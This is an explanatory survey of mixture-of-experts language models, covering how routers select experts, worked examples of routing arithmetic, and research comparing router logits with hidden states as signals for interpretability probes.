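# Router outputs of mixture-of-experts language models as an interpretability signal, compared with hidden states

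## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses experts for each token

The layers of a mixture-of-experts language model contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, but only a few of them process each token. A small component called the router computes a score for each expert and selects those with the highest scores. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record these scores, and researchers use them for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text.

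Most interpretability research works instead with hidden states, the long vectors that a model passes from layer to layer. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) compares router outputs with hidden states in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, where a hidden state has 2,048 numbers and the router of one layer produces 128. The router normally computes its scores from a hidden state alone, so any information the scores contain about a token is already in that vector. The scores could still be worth recording if they are easier to store, to interpret or to gather from every layer at once.

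### How common the design is

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) recounts that Jacobs and colleagues proposed a gating network with local experts in 1991. In such early systems, all the experts usually ran on every input, so computation grew in proportion to the number of experts. Shazeer and colleagues later ran only the few top-scoring experts, which let a network grow without a matching rise in computation per input. Google's GShard then used such layers in a large translation model with two experts per token, and Google's Switch Transformer reduced the number to one.

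By 2026 most large models with downloadable weights had adopted the design. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online collection of fact sheets, has 77 entries dated between February and October 2026. Of these, 57 are mixture-of-experts models, and the largest of the other 20 has 33 billion parameters. One person picked the entries, and they do not cover closed models, so the proportion is only a rough guide to the field. Raschka's companion table, *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, lists the share of parameters that each of 75 sparse models uses on a token, from 2.9% to 20.8%. The largest model in the table, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them per token, running 16 of 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer.

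### From text to hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector at that layer.

An ordinary layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and this running sum is the residual stream. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the layer in two lines, where X is the state that enters, H the state after attention, Y the state that leaves, and LN a normalisation that rescales a vector before use:

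H = X + Attention(LN(X))

Y = H + FeedForward(LN(H))

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention step of a standard transformer layer but replaces the single feed-forward network with a router and a set of experts. The router receives LN(H), the normalised state after attention, which already reflects the token's context.

"The hidden state of layer 12" can mean several vectors, which affects comparisons with router outputs. *Routes of Reasoning* uses the hidden states that enter each layer (X), but its router logits are computed from LN(H) in the same layer, after one more attention step. Router scores are guaranteed to contain nothing new only when compared with the vector that the router receives.

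Not every layer has a router. MiniMax M3, one of the models in Raschka's gallery, has ordinary feed-forward networks in its first three layers and experts in the other 57.

### From hidden state to expert output

Let h stand for the normalised state of one token after attention. The router is usually a single matrix W with one row per expert, each row as long as h. Multiplying the two gives the router logits, z = Wh. Each logit is the dot product of h with one expert's row, so it is large when h points in the direction of that row. A softmax then turns the logits into routing weights, which are positive and sum to one over all experts of the layer:

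pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The router selects the k experts with the largest routing weights. Dividing each of these k weights by their sum gives the gate weights:

gᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ, where j runs over the selected experts only

Each selected expert is a feed-forward network that computes an output from h. The layer multiplies each output by its gate weight, sums the results and adds the sum to the residual stream. The next layer repeats this with its own router and experts, so expert 5 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 5 in another.

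For example, suppose the hidden state is (2, 1, 0, 3) and the router has three experts, whose rows are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and 3. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09, and dividing them by their sum, 30.19, gives routing weights of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If k = 2, experts 3 and 1 run for this token and expert 2 does not. The routing weights of the two chosen experts add up to 0.91, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives gate weights of about 0.73 for expert 3 and 0.27 for expert 1.

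Li defines gate weights as a softmax over the selected logits alone. This gives the same result because the sum over all experts cancels out. In the example, exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)) is again 0.73. Other variations do change the weights. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a model that multiplies expert outputs by the routing weights without rescaling them, so the weights in the example would be 0.67 and 0.24.

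Some models replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each logit independently to a number between 0 and 1, and normalise afterwards. The three logits of the example become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.95. The router still selects the same two experts, but their gate weights are now 0.52 and 0.48, much closer than under the softmax. Raschka lists sigmoid routing for Tencent's Hy3-preview and Poolside's Laguna XS.2, and includes hash-based routing among the features of DeepSeek's V4 models. In its usual form, hash routing assigns experts by a fixed function of the token's identity, so the choice carries no information about context. Anyone comparing routing across models first has to check which rule each model uses.

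### Shared experts and load balancing

Many models also have shared experts, which process every token. According to Li, the DeepSeekMoE design used them to hold knowledge needed for all tokens, so that the other experts would not each have to learn it. The router does not score shared experts, so routing records do not include them, and Wang, Fayyaz and Peng leave them out of their analysis for this reason. Some models have no shared experts. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 128 experts per layer, none of them shared. Sources differ on the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. Raschka's fact sheet lists one shared expert, while the table of models in *Routes of Reasoning* lists none.

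Training adds a complication of its own. Without some counter-pressure, a few experts can end up with most of the tokens while the others learn little, a failure that Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, call expert collapse. Uneven use is also a problem for hardware, since experts often sit on different chips and the busiest chip holds up the rest. Developers respond with load balancing, which spreads tokens more evenly over the experts. A common method adds a penalty to the training objective. In the form that *EMO* uses, the penalty is

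L = n Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of experts that the router can choose from, fᵢ the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ the average routing weight of expert i. With three experts and one selected per token, the penalty is 1 when tokens and weights are spread evenly. It approaches 3 when one expert takes everything.

The penalty's effect depends on how much text it is computed over. Wang and colleagues found in *EMO* that a penalty computed over only a few documents pushes the tokens of a single document towards many different experts. They wanted each document to use a small pool of experts, so they computed the penalty over a much larger and more varied batch.

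Another approach to load balancing gives each expert a bias, which training raises or lowers according to how many tokens the expert receives. The router adds this bias before selecting experts, so the selected experts may not be those with the highest raw logits. A researcher who reconstructs the selection from logits alone will therefore sometimes get it wrong. Many models also have a penalty called the z-loss, which keeps the logits from growing too large. Li distinguishes it from load balancing because it does not even out the use of experts.

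Load balancing matters for interpretability because it makes the choice of experts depend partly on a training pressure unrelated to meaning. It also affects which parts of the hidden state the router responds to.

### Four records of one routing decision

A researcher can save the result of routing at four stages, and each stage discards something.

| Record | In the worked example | What it discards |
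|---|---|---|
| Router logits | 2, 1, 3 | Everything in the hidden state that does not affect the scores |
| Routing weights (softmax) | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 | Also any constant added to all the logits |
| Selected experts | 3 and 1 | All magnitudes, including how narrowly an expert won or lost |
| Gate weights | 0.73 for expert 3, 0.27 for expert 1 | The scores of all experts that did not run |

Adding 10 to all three logits in the example would not change the routing weights that the softmax returns. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng use logits but first subtract each token's mean logit, which removes this common shift. Gate weights lose much more information. For example, if the logit of expert 2 were −5 instead of 1, the gate weights would still be 0.73 and 0.27.

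The list of selected experts holds the least information per token of the router's outputs, but it can still vary widely. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, which allows about 1.4 trillion different sets per layer. The list also shows directly which parts of the network ran. For this reason, Wang and colleagues, in *Routes of Reasoning*, use logits to predict what a model is doing and selections to find the experts involved.

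Researchers often condense router outputs. An expert usage profile counts how often each expert runs over a stretch of text, without recording the order of the tokens. A routing embedding joins the routing weights of all layers into one long vector. Two studies of "routing" may therefore use quite different data, and a negative result for selected experts does not imply a negative result for router logits.

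### Probes and their scores

Researchers usually find out what a set of internal numbers contains by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts some property of the text from those numbers. *Routes of Reasoning* trains a probe to predict which of six kinds of reasoning step a token belongs to, such as planning, deriving or checking, using labels from a separate language model. For each kind, the probe computes a weighted sum of one layer's 128 logits, then predicts the kind with the highest sum. The researchers fitted the weights on 219 problems, used 49 others to choose the layer and settings, and tested the probe on a further 62. Splitting the data by problem prevents the probe from scoring higher because it saw part of the same solution in training.

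Probes need labels, so they can find only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions, called features, respond to a recognisable concept, which makes features the main alternative to experts as units of interpretation.

Studies mostly report a probe's success as F1 or AUROC. F1 is the harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), of precision (P), the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right, and recall (R), the share of true cases that it finds. If a text has 10 checking steps and the probe flags 8 steps, 6 of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall 0.60 and F1 about 0.67. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 across classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. It can differ greatly from accuracy.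 In *Routes of Reasoning*, always guessing the most frequent kind of step gives a macro-F1 of only 0.096, although the arithmetic implies that this guess is right about 40% of the time.

AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on the threshold the researcher sets between yes and no. The two measures use different scales, so an AUROC of 0.75 cannot be called better than an F1 of 0.70.

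A high score on either scale shows that the numbers contain information about the property, but that information may only reflect the wording of the text. For example, models often begin a check with the word "Wait", so a probe that only detected this word would appear to detect checking. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng therefore also trained probes on the text itself to measure how well wording alone predicts the property.

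A high probe score also does not show that the model uses the information. This is true even of router logits, although the model uses them to select experts. In the worked example, the logit of expert 2 could take any value below 2 without changing the layer's output, as long as the model rescales its gate weights, but a probe trained on all the logits can still use that value. Selected experts and gate weights do affect the output, but an expert that runs often during checking steps may contribute nothing specific to checking. Wang and colleagues write that such associations "do not by themselves establish what an expert causally controls". To establish that, a researcher has to change the routing and observe how the model's behavior changes.

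## What the router reads from the hidden state and what it ignores

Most routers compute a token's logits as z = Wh, where W is the router's matrix and h is the token's normalised hidden state after attention in the same layer. This equation alone determines how much information about a token the logits can contain and which changes to the hidden state cannot affect them. Experiments are needed to find out which kinds of information in a trained model's hidden states can affect the logits.

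### Probes on logits are probes on the hidden state

The router logits z depend only on the hidden state h, so a probe can't find any information in z that is absent from h. Many different hidden states produce the same logits, so h can contain information that z lacks.

For linear probes the relation is exact. A linear probe on the logits computes a score a·z + b, where a holds one weight per expert and b is a constant. Substituting z = Wh gives

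a·z + b = (Wᵀa)·h + b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the hidden state h with weights Wᵀa, which are a weighted sum of the rows of the router matrix W. The set of all such sums is the router's row space, so a linear probe on the logits is equivalent to a linear probe on h whose weights lie in that space.

In the previous section's example, the hidden state was (2, 1, 0, 3), the router rows were (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), and the logits were 2, 1 and 3. A probe with weights 1, −1 and 0.5 on these logits returns 2 − 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The equivalent probe on the hidden state has weights (1.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and returns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. No choice of weights on the logits gives any weight to the 3 in the fourth position, because every router row has a zero there.

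It follows that the best linear probe on the hidden state h fits its training data at least as well as the best linear probe on the router logits z. On new text, the probe on z can do better because it has fewer weights and is less likely to overfit. If it does, the logits have made the property easier to learn, but they contain no information about it that the hidden state lacks.

Routing weights and selected experts are non-linear functions of h, so a linear probe on them may succeed where a linear probe on h fails, though a suitable non-linear probe on h would then match it. A few models compute their router logits with a small multi-layer network instead of a single matrix. In these models, a linear probe on the logits is no longer equivalent to a linear probe on h, but the logits still contain no information that h lacks.

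*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) trained linear probes on eight models to tell correct reasoning steps from erroneous ones. As expected, probes on the router's input scored highest, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.92, followed by probes on the router's logits (0.80 to 0.88) and on the weights of the selected experts (0.69 to 0.79).

### The offset that softmax removes

Some changes to the hidden state raise all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output the same. Suppose each row of the example router had a 1 in the third position instead of a 0. Changing the third number of the hidden state from 0 to 5 would then raise the logits from 2, 1 and 3 to 7, 6 and 8 without changing the routing weights. A probe could detect this change from the logits but not from the routing weights.

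With sigmoid routing, the selected experts stay the same, but the gate weights change from 0.52 and 0.48 to almost exactly 0.50 each, because the sigmoid of any large number is close to 1.

In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) remove the offset by subtracting the router's average row from every row. With n experts, this leaves at most n − 1 independent directions. All four models they examined had exactly n − 1: 15 directions for 16 experts, 31 for 32, 61 for 62 and 63 for 64. The centred routers selected the same experts as the originals for every token.

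### What a record of every layer adds

A layer's router logits are computed from its hidden state, so they can't contain information that the state lacks. Logits from all layers together can contain information missing from the final hidden state, because the residual stream is a running sum and later layers can cancel what earlier ones added. Suppose the hidden states of two tokens differ only in their first number, which is 2 for one token and 5 for the other. If a late expert adds −2 to the first and −5 to the second, the final state no longer distinguishes the tokens, but the logits of an earlier router that reads this number still do.

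Comparisons between router logits and hidden states also depend on how many layers of each are used. The logits of all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B come to 6,144 numbers per token, three times as many as one hidden state. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng found that one layer of logits predicted the kind of reasoning step with a macro-F1 of 0.608, against 0.658 for the best single layer of hidden states. Joining the logits of nine layers raised the score to 0.659. Hidden states from all 48 layers would contain everything in the logits and more, but they come to 98,304 numbers per token.

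Routers at different depths also respond to different sources. The state that reaches a router is the normalised sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and everything that attention and experts have added since. In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this to split each expert's logit into one contribution per source, dividing every part by the same number that normalises the whole sum. They measure a source's influence by how much its contributions vary between experts, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change which experts are selected.

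In the small open model OLMoE, the token embedding strongly influenced the first two routers directly, but this direct influence fell quickly in later layers. After the first few layers, the outputs of earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually influenced the router more than attention outputs did. A record of router scores from all layers therefore combines early scores that depend heavily on the token itself with later scores that depend mostly on what the model has computed from it.

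### Splitting a hidden state in two

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, separate what a router can read from what it cannot. They apply singular value decomposition to the router's matrix, which writes it as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V that belong to non-zero singular values are perpendicular directions of length one, and together they span the row space. The two parts of the hidden state are then

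h_visible = VVᵀh

h_blind = h − h_visible

The router-visible part of the hidden state h is its projection onto the row space of the router matrix W. The router-blind part is the remainder, which W maps to zero. This split has no parameters to fit, so it is exact for any model whose router is a single matrix.

In the worked example, the decomposition gives the directions (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), with singular values of about 1.73 and 1. There are only two directions for three experts because the third row is the sum of the other two. The hidden state's components along these directions are 2.12 and 0.71, so its visible part is (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) + (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) = (2, 1, 0, 0). The blind part is (0, 0, 0, 3), and replacing that 3 with any other number leaves the logits at 2, 1 and 3.

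The selected experts receive the whole hidden state, so the part that the router cannot read still affects what they compute. That part can also affect the router indirectly, because normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size. If the unread part is larger, all the logits shrink by the same factor. Their ranking stays the same, but under a softmax the gate weights move closer together.

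The part of the hidden state visible to the router always spans few directions, at most one per expert. Among the six models that Ye and colleagues studied, this limit ranges from 32 of 2,880 directions (about 1%) in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 128 of 2,048 (about 6%) in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### What the two parts contain

Ye and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through the six models, which have between 7 and 106 billion parameters. They trained probes on each part to predict the top-scoring expert in the same layer and in the next one. The approximate accuracies were:

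| Part of the hidden state | Top expert, same layer | Top expert, next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% result is a check on the method, since the visible part completely determines the logits. The 67% result is more informative, because it shows that the blind part predicts the router's choice even though it cannot influence that choice in its own layer. The two parts must therefore carry overlapping information, so a property can correlate with routing even if the router doesn't read it.

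Ye and colleagues interpret the right-hand column as evidence that experts transform the blind part into the signal that drives the next router. Their claim that what drives routing at one layer "becomes irrelevant at the next" is stronger than the probes support. With 32 to 128 experts per layer, a random guess would be right 1% to 3% of the time, so 35% accuracy is far above chance. The blind part is also much larger than the part the router reads. If the routers of two adjacent layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B read unrelated directions, about 94% of what the later one reads would fall in the earlier one's blind part by chance.

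The researchers also tested both parts for three surface features: the language of the text, the identity of the token and its position in the sequence. In all six models, the blind part contained more information about each feature at every layer. Their appendix shows that the gap is widest in the middle layers, where the visible part contains very little of this information, and narrows in the first and last layers. The narrowing in the first layers fits Li and colleagues' finding that token embeddings directly influence the earliest routers. These comparisons do not correct for size either, so some of the gap may come simply from the blind part having many more directions.

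A clustering experiment by Ye and colleagues helps explain why router outputs may be easier to interpret. In gpt-oss-20b, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each layer, using the visible part, the blind part or the whole hidden state, and then grouped tokens that shared clusters from layer 8 to layer 16. Samples of ten tokens from a group contained on average 1.1 different tokens for the blind part, 1.4 for the whole state and 4.3 for the visible part. An automated check rated at least 95% of the groups as interpretable for all three. Clustering by the whole state mostly collected repetitions of one word, while clustering by the visible part grouped different words with a similar function. The whole state also contains this similarity, since it includes the visible part, but differences between words obscured it.

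A property encoded entirely in the part of the hidden state that a layer's router ignores does not affect that layer's router logits, even if a probe on the hidden state could easily detect it.

### How the visible part changes from layer to layer

Ye and colleagues describe the visible part as rotating with depth. They measured the cosine similarity between each part and its counterpart in the next layer, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The blind part settled at 0.75 to 0.90, and the visible part was much less stable. Some of this difference arises because each layer has its own router, so the visible parts of two layers lie in different sets of directions and may be nearly perpendicular even if they carry the same information.

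Labzin and colleagues addressed both this problem and the difference in size. They compared the visible part with an equal number of the directions along which hidden states vary most, a standard summary known as principal component analysis. Using text from Wikipedia, they asked how well each could be predicted one layer ahead and how well it recovered the selected experts:

| Model | Variance predicted one layer ahead: visible part | Same, principal components | Selected experts recovered: visible part | Same, principal components |
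|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 54% | 86% | 99.9% | 79.8% |
| OLMoE | 50% | 79% | 99.8% | 66.9% |
| Phi-tiny | 42% | 86% | 98.9% | 40.5% |
| IBM shared-expert model | 37% | 81% | 99.8% | 58.9% |

The part of the hidden state that the router reads is harder to predict across layers than the part it ignores, even when the two are the same size. This supports the claim that the part it reads changes faster. The strongest directions of the hidden state are also a poor substitute for this part for recovering expert choices.

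However, much of the apparent rotation comes from comparing layers in different coordinates. Labzin and colleagues fitted one rotation per layer to align the visible parts of the same tokens across layers as closely as possible. In the original coordinates, a single linear map shared by all layers predicted 3% to 22% of the variance in the next layer's visible part. After alignment it predicted 39% to 71%, not far below the 49% to 79% predicted by maps fitted separately to each pair of layers. Much of what one router reads therefore carries over to the next in a different orientation. Averaging or sharing router weights across layers still badly damaged the models, so experts are not interchangeable between layers.

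Information about later routing also reaches much further than one layer. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) built small models with 16 routed experts per layer. In these models, a separate vector of 128 numbers accumulates information for the routers. To test whether this vector held anything special, they compared it with 128 directions of the ordinary hidden state, chosen to predict later expert choices. They used probes to predict the top expert one, four and eight layers ahead, and scored them on tokens whose two selected expert numbers differed between the layers.

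Using the ordinary hidden state to predict the top expert several layers later gave an average accuracy of 83.4% in models based on SmolLM2 and 84.1% in models based on Gemma. Using the added vector gave 81.2% and 77.4%. A hidden state from the middle of these networks thus contains most of the information needed for this prediction, so recording every router may add less new information than one would expect from the number of logits. However, these models are small, and their routers have an input that ordinary routers lack.

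### Similar states give similar logits, but not the reverse

A router that is a single matrix W produces similar logits for two nearly identical hidden states. The distance between the logits is at most the distance between the states multiplied by the largest singular value of W, which is about 1.73 in the worked example. Raising the first number of the hidden state by 0.1 in that example changes the logits by 0.1, 0 and 0.1. This is a distance of about 0.14, which is below the limit of about 0.17.

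*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick refines this limit using the data. Let Π be the projection onto the r directions that account for most of the size of the hidden states in a sample of text. For any two tokens i and j,

‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

Here ‖WΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector lying in those directions. The proof separates the difference between the two states into a part along those directions and a remainder, then bounds each. If the remainder is negligible, states that are similar along the main directions have similar logits.

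The researchers compared all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. When they plotted the distance between router logits against the distance between hidden states, the points formed a triangular cloud. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar logits, but pairs with different hidden states had logits anywhere from nearly equal to far apart. In the worked example, (2, 1, 0, 3) and (2, 1, 0, −50) are very different states with identical logits because the router ignores the fourth coordinate.

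The paper's proposition and plots support only the claim that hidden-state similarity is sufficient to explain similar expert usage, although the abstract calls this similarity "both necessary and sufficient." In DeepSeek V2 Lite, actual differences between logits were far below the upper limit. Using the data directions tightened the simple limit only slightly, because the router already reads mostly from those directions.

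Similar logits usually select the same experts, but a small change can alter the selection when logits at the cutoff are nearly tied. By an exact condition from Labzin and colleagues, the selection cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest rejected one. In the worked example with two selected experts, that gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the selection stays the same if every logit changes by less than 0.5.

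The router's lower-ranked expert choices change most easily. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed the weaker directions from the hidden states of 50,000 tokens of mathematical text, keeping 1,200 of the 2,048 directions. The top expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Small components of the hidden state may therefore have little effect on the logits overall but still determine which experts fill the lower ranks.

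### How load balancing hides what tokens share

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's second proposition concerns how load balancing affects what the router reads. The hidden states of different tokens often share a large component. The researchers model this as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the same for all tokens and the ξᵢ average to zero. Their simplified balancing loss is the squared distance between the average routing weights and a uniform distribution.

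When logits are small, the softmax is almost linear. With n experts, the routing weight of expert e is approximately

pₑ ≈ 1/n + (zₑ − z̄)/n

where z̄ is the token's mean logit. Averaging over tokens makes the individual parts cancel, so only the logits of the shared part, Wμ, can make the average uneven. The loss is smallest when μ contributes the same amount to every logit, and the softmax ignores such an offset. Balancing therefore pushes the router to disregard what all tokens have in common.

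In the worked example, a shared part of (2, 0, 0, 0) would add 2, 0 and 2 to the logits of experts 1, 2 and 3, giving experts 1 and 3 an advantage on every token. Training for balance would have to change the rows to remove this advantage. A shared part of (0, 0, 0, 3) would add nothing to any logit, so it would need no correction.

The derivation assumes small logits and a router with no other objective. In practice, the balancing loss is a small addition to the training objective, so the researchers expect routers to weaken the shared direction rather than ignore it completely. As expected, the routers of gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek V2 Lite, both trained with a balancing loss, responded less to the strongest shared direction than to the next two. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states of different tokens became more alike with depth, but the router outputs did not become more alike after layer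 11.

Trinity Mini and Moonlight, whose developers balanced the experts without this loss, showed no such suppression. This agrees with the proposition but does not isolate the cause. Both models were also trained with a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), Muon instead of AdamW. In Trinity Mini, hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so there was less of a shared direction to suppress. Moonlight has the same architecture as DeepSeek V2 Lite, so architecture cannot explain the difference between those two models, but the optimiser still could. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in the balancing loss.

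If the proposition holds in practice, what the router ignores depends on which tokens the loss is averaged over. In a batch of a few documents, the shared part includes their topic, so the router would learn to ignore topic. This would help explain why balancing over small batches scatters the tokens of one document across many experts, as *EMO* found.

Ye and colleagues also conclude that routers amplify the hidden-state values that are already large, which at first sight conflicts with the suppression of shared directions. They found that router weights tend to be largest in the dimensions where hidden states have the largest values, with an average correlation of about 0.6. In the layers they list, a probe that used only the 2% of dimensions with the largest values predicted the top expert with 31% to 78% accuracy, compared with 1% to 6% for a random 2%.

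Both results can be true of the same router, because it can put its largest weights on the positions with the largest values and still be unaffected by what those positions have in common across tokens. Suppose the part of the hidden state that all tokens share points along (1, 1, 0, 0). A router row of (1, −1, 0, 0) has its largest weights at the same two positions, but its product with the shared part is zero, so its output depends only on the difference between the two values.

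### Routing without a router matrix

The model learns its hidden states and its router together, so the visible part depends on how both are trained. *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) tested how much the router's weights contribute by removing them and using fixed positions in the hidden state as the logits, one for each expert. With eight experts and a hidden state of 768 numbers, the last eight numbers are the logits, so they form the visible part and the other 760 form the blind part.

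The language models trained in the main experiment were about the size of GPT-2, with eight experts per layer, and the router selected two for each token. The table gives accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and perplexity (lower is better) on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Source of the logits | HellaSwag accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
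|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 38.5% | 19.3 |
| Last eight numbers of the hidden state | 39.0% | 18.9 |
| Fixed random matrix applied to the hidden state | 38.9% | 20.1 |
| New random numbers each time | 32.8% | 35.0 |
| No experts (ordinary feed-forward layers) | 33.3% | 31.6 |

Choosing experts at random removed their benefit, so the choice has to depend on the token. But the matrix that produces the logits did not need to be learned. When Mohamud and colleagues repeated the comparison with three training runs each, the average validation losses were 2.711 for the learned router and 2.712 for Self-Routing, a difference well within the variation between runs.

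Self-Routing also spread tokens more evenly. On a scale where 1 means equal use of all experts, it averaged 0.724 across layers, against 0.617 for the learned router. These models had no balancing loss, which may favour Self-Routing. In separate runs on a model built from a 135-million-parameter design, adding a balancing loss reduced validation loss from 2.842 to 2.821 for the learned router, but only from 2.838 to 2.833 for Self-Routing. The largest language models in the study had about two billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the much larger models in common use.

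The experiment shows that training can move routing information to wherever the router reads. In the trained Self-Routing models, plots of the eight designated numbers separated tokens by expert more clearly than plots of other numbers from the same hidden states. Even positions that the researchers had picked at random before training came to carry routing information. The signal a router reads is therefore partly a result of training the model with that router, and the hidden states of a model without experts may not contain the same signal in an equally accessible form.

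## What the selection of a single expert says about the input

A router scores experts using only part of the hidden state, so each selection reflects some property of the token and its context. If researchers could name that property for every expert, a routing record would become a readable description of the text, with one expert for legal citations, for example, and another for closing brackets. However, each name would have to cover a lot of text, because OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts per layer and gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32, so the average expert in both models runs for one token in eight.

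### Tokens rather than topics

The first evidence came from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts, two of which run for each token. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) counted how often each expert ran on different parts of the Pile, a large text collection sorted by source. They looked for experts that specialized in mathematics, biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern. Expert use in the first, middle and last layers was very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. It differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics exercises.

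The form of the text had a clearer effect on expert selection. Indentation in program code always went to the same experts, and the word "self" in Python often went through a single expert even though it spans several tokens. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same top expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% under random assignment. Uneven use of the experts could explain some of this difference, but it suggests that the selection partly reflects something neighbouring tokens share.

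Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenMoE* that routing in the models they trained depended mostly on the token's identity and very little on context. The assignment of tokens to experts formed early in training and then hardly changed.

Both results may partly reflect how these particular models were trained. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute the OpenMoE result to insufficient training. The 8-billion-parameter OpenMoE model answered only about 26% of the four-option questions in the MMLU benchmark correctly, which is close to guessing. They suspect that Mixtral's experts differ so little because of upcycling, in which developers start all the experts from one trained feed-forward network. They did not test either explanation.

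Token identity still helps predict expert selection in newer models, but more in some layers than others. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) predicted selection from a table of which experts each token usually goes to. The table reached a macro-F1 of 0.56 in layer 11 of OLMoE. In gpt-oss-20b it reached 0.47 in layer 4, but only 0.30 in layer 12 and 0.37 in layer 20. Always predicting "selected" would score about 0.22. The higher score in gpt-oss-20b's early layer fits the finding of Li and colleagues that token embeddings directly influence the first routers.

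### The same word in different contexts

Which experts a word goes to depends partly on its context. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and a coding context. The selected experts were largely the same in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They found a similar result for a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compares the experts selected for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The small model it studies, with about 80 million parameters, makes three successive selections of four experts within a layer. In each of the first two selections, one of the four experts was the same in both contexts. The paper reports this as a difference of 86%, because six of the seven experts used across the two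 contexts were not shared. In the third selection, two of the four experts were the same.

These tests each use one word, and neither includes a pair of contexts in which the word keeps its meaning, so the experts might change with any change of wording. *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) compared same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, using 1,000 sentence pairs from the Words-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same target word. Each prompt asked the model to define the word in its context and ended by repeating the word.

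The researchers counted how many experts the two sentences of a pair shared at each layer and corrected for chance:

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections share 8 × 8/256 = 0.25 experts on average. If the selections for a word in two sentences share four experts, the overlap score, corrected for chance, is (4 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25), or about 0.48. In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the overlap was lower when the word had different meanings in the two sentences (p < 0.001 for each model), and this difference in overlap was greatest in the middle layers.

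The routers of all three models therefore respond to context. They may respond more to the topic of the sentence than to the sense of the word, because sentences that use a word in different senses are often about different things. The effect was larger in larger models, but three models are weak evidence about the effect of scale. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 also has 32 times as many experts per layer as Mixtral and a different training history.

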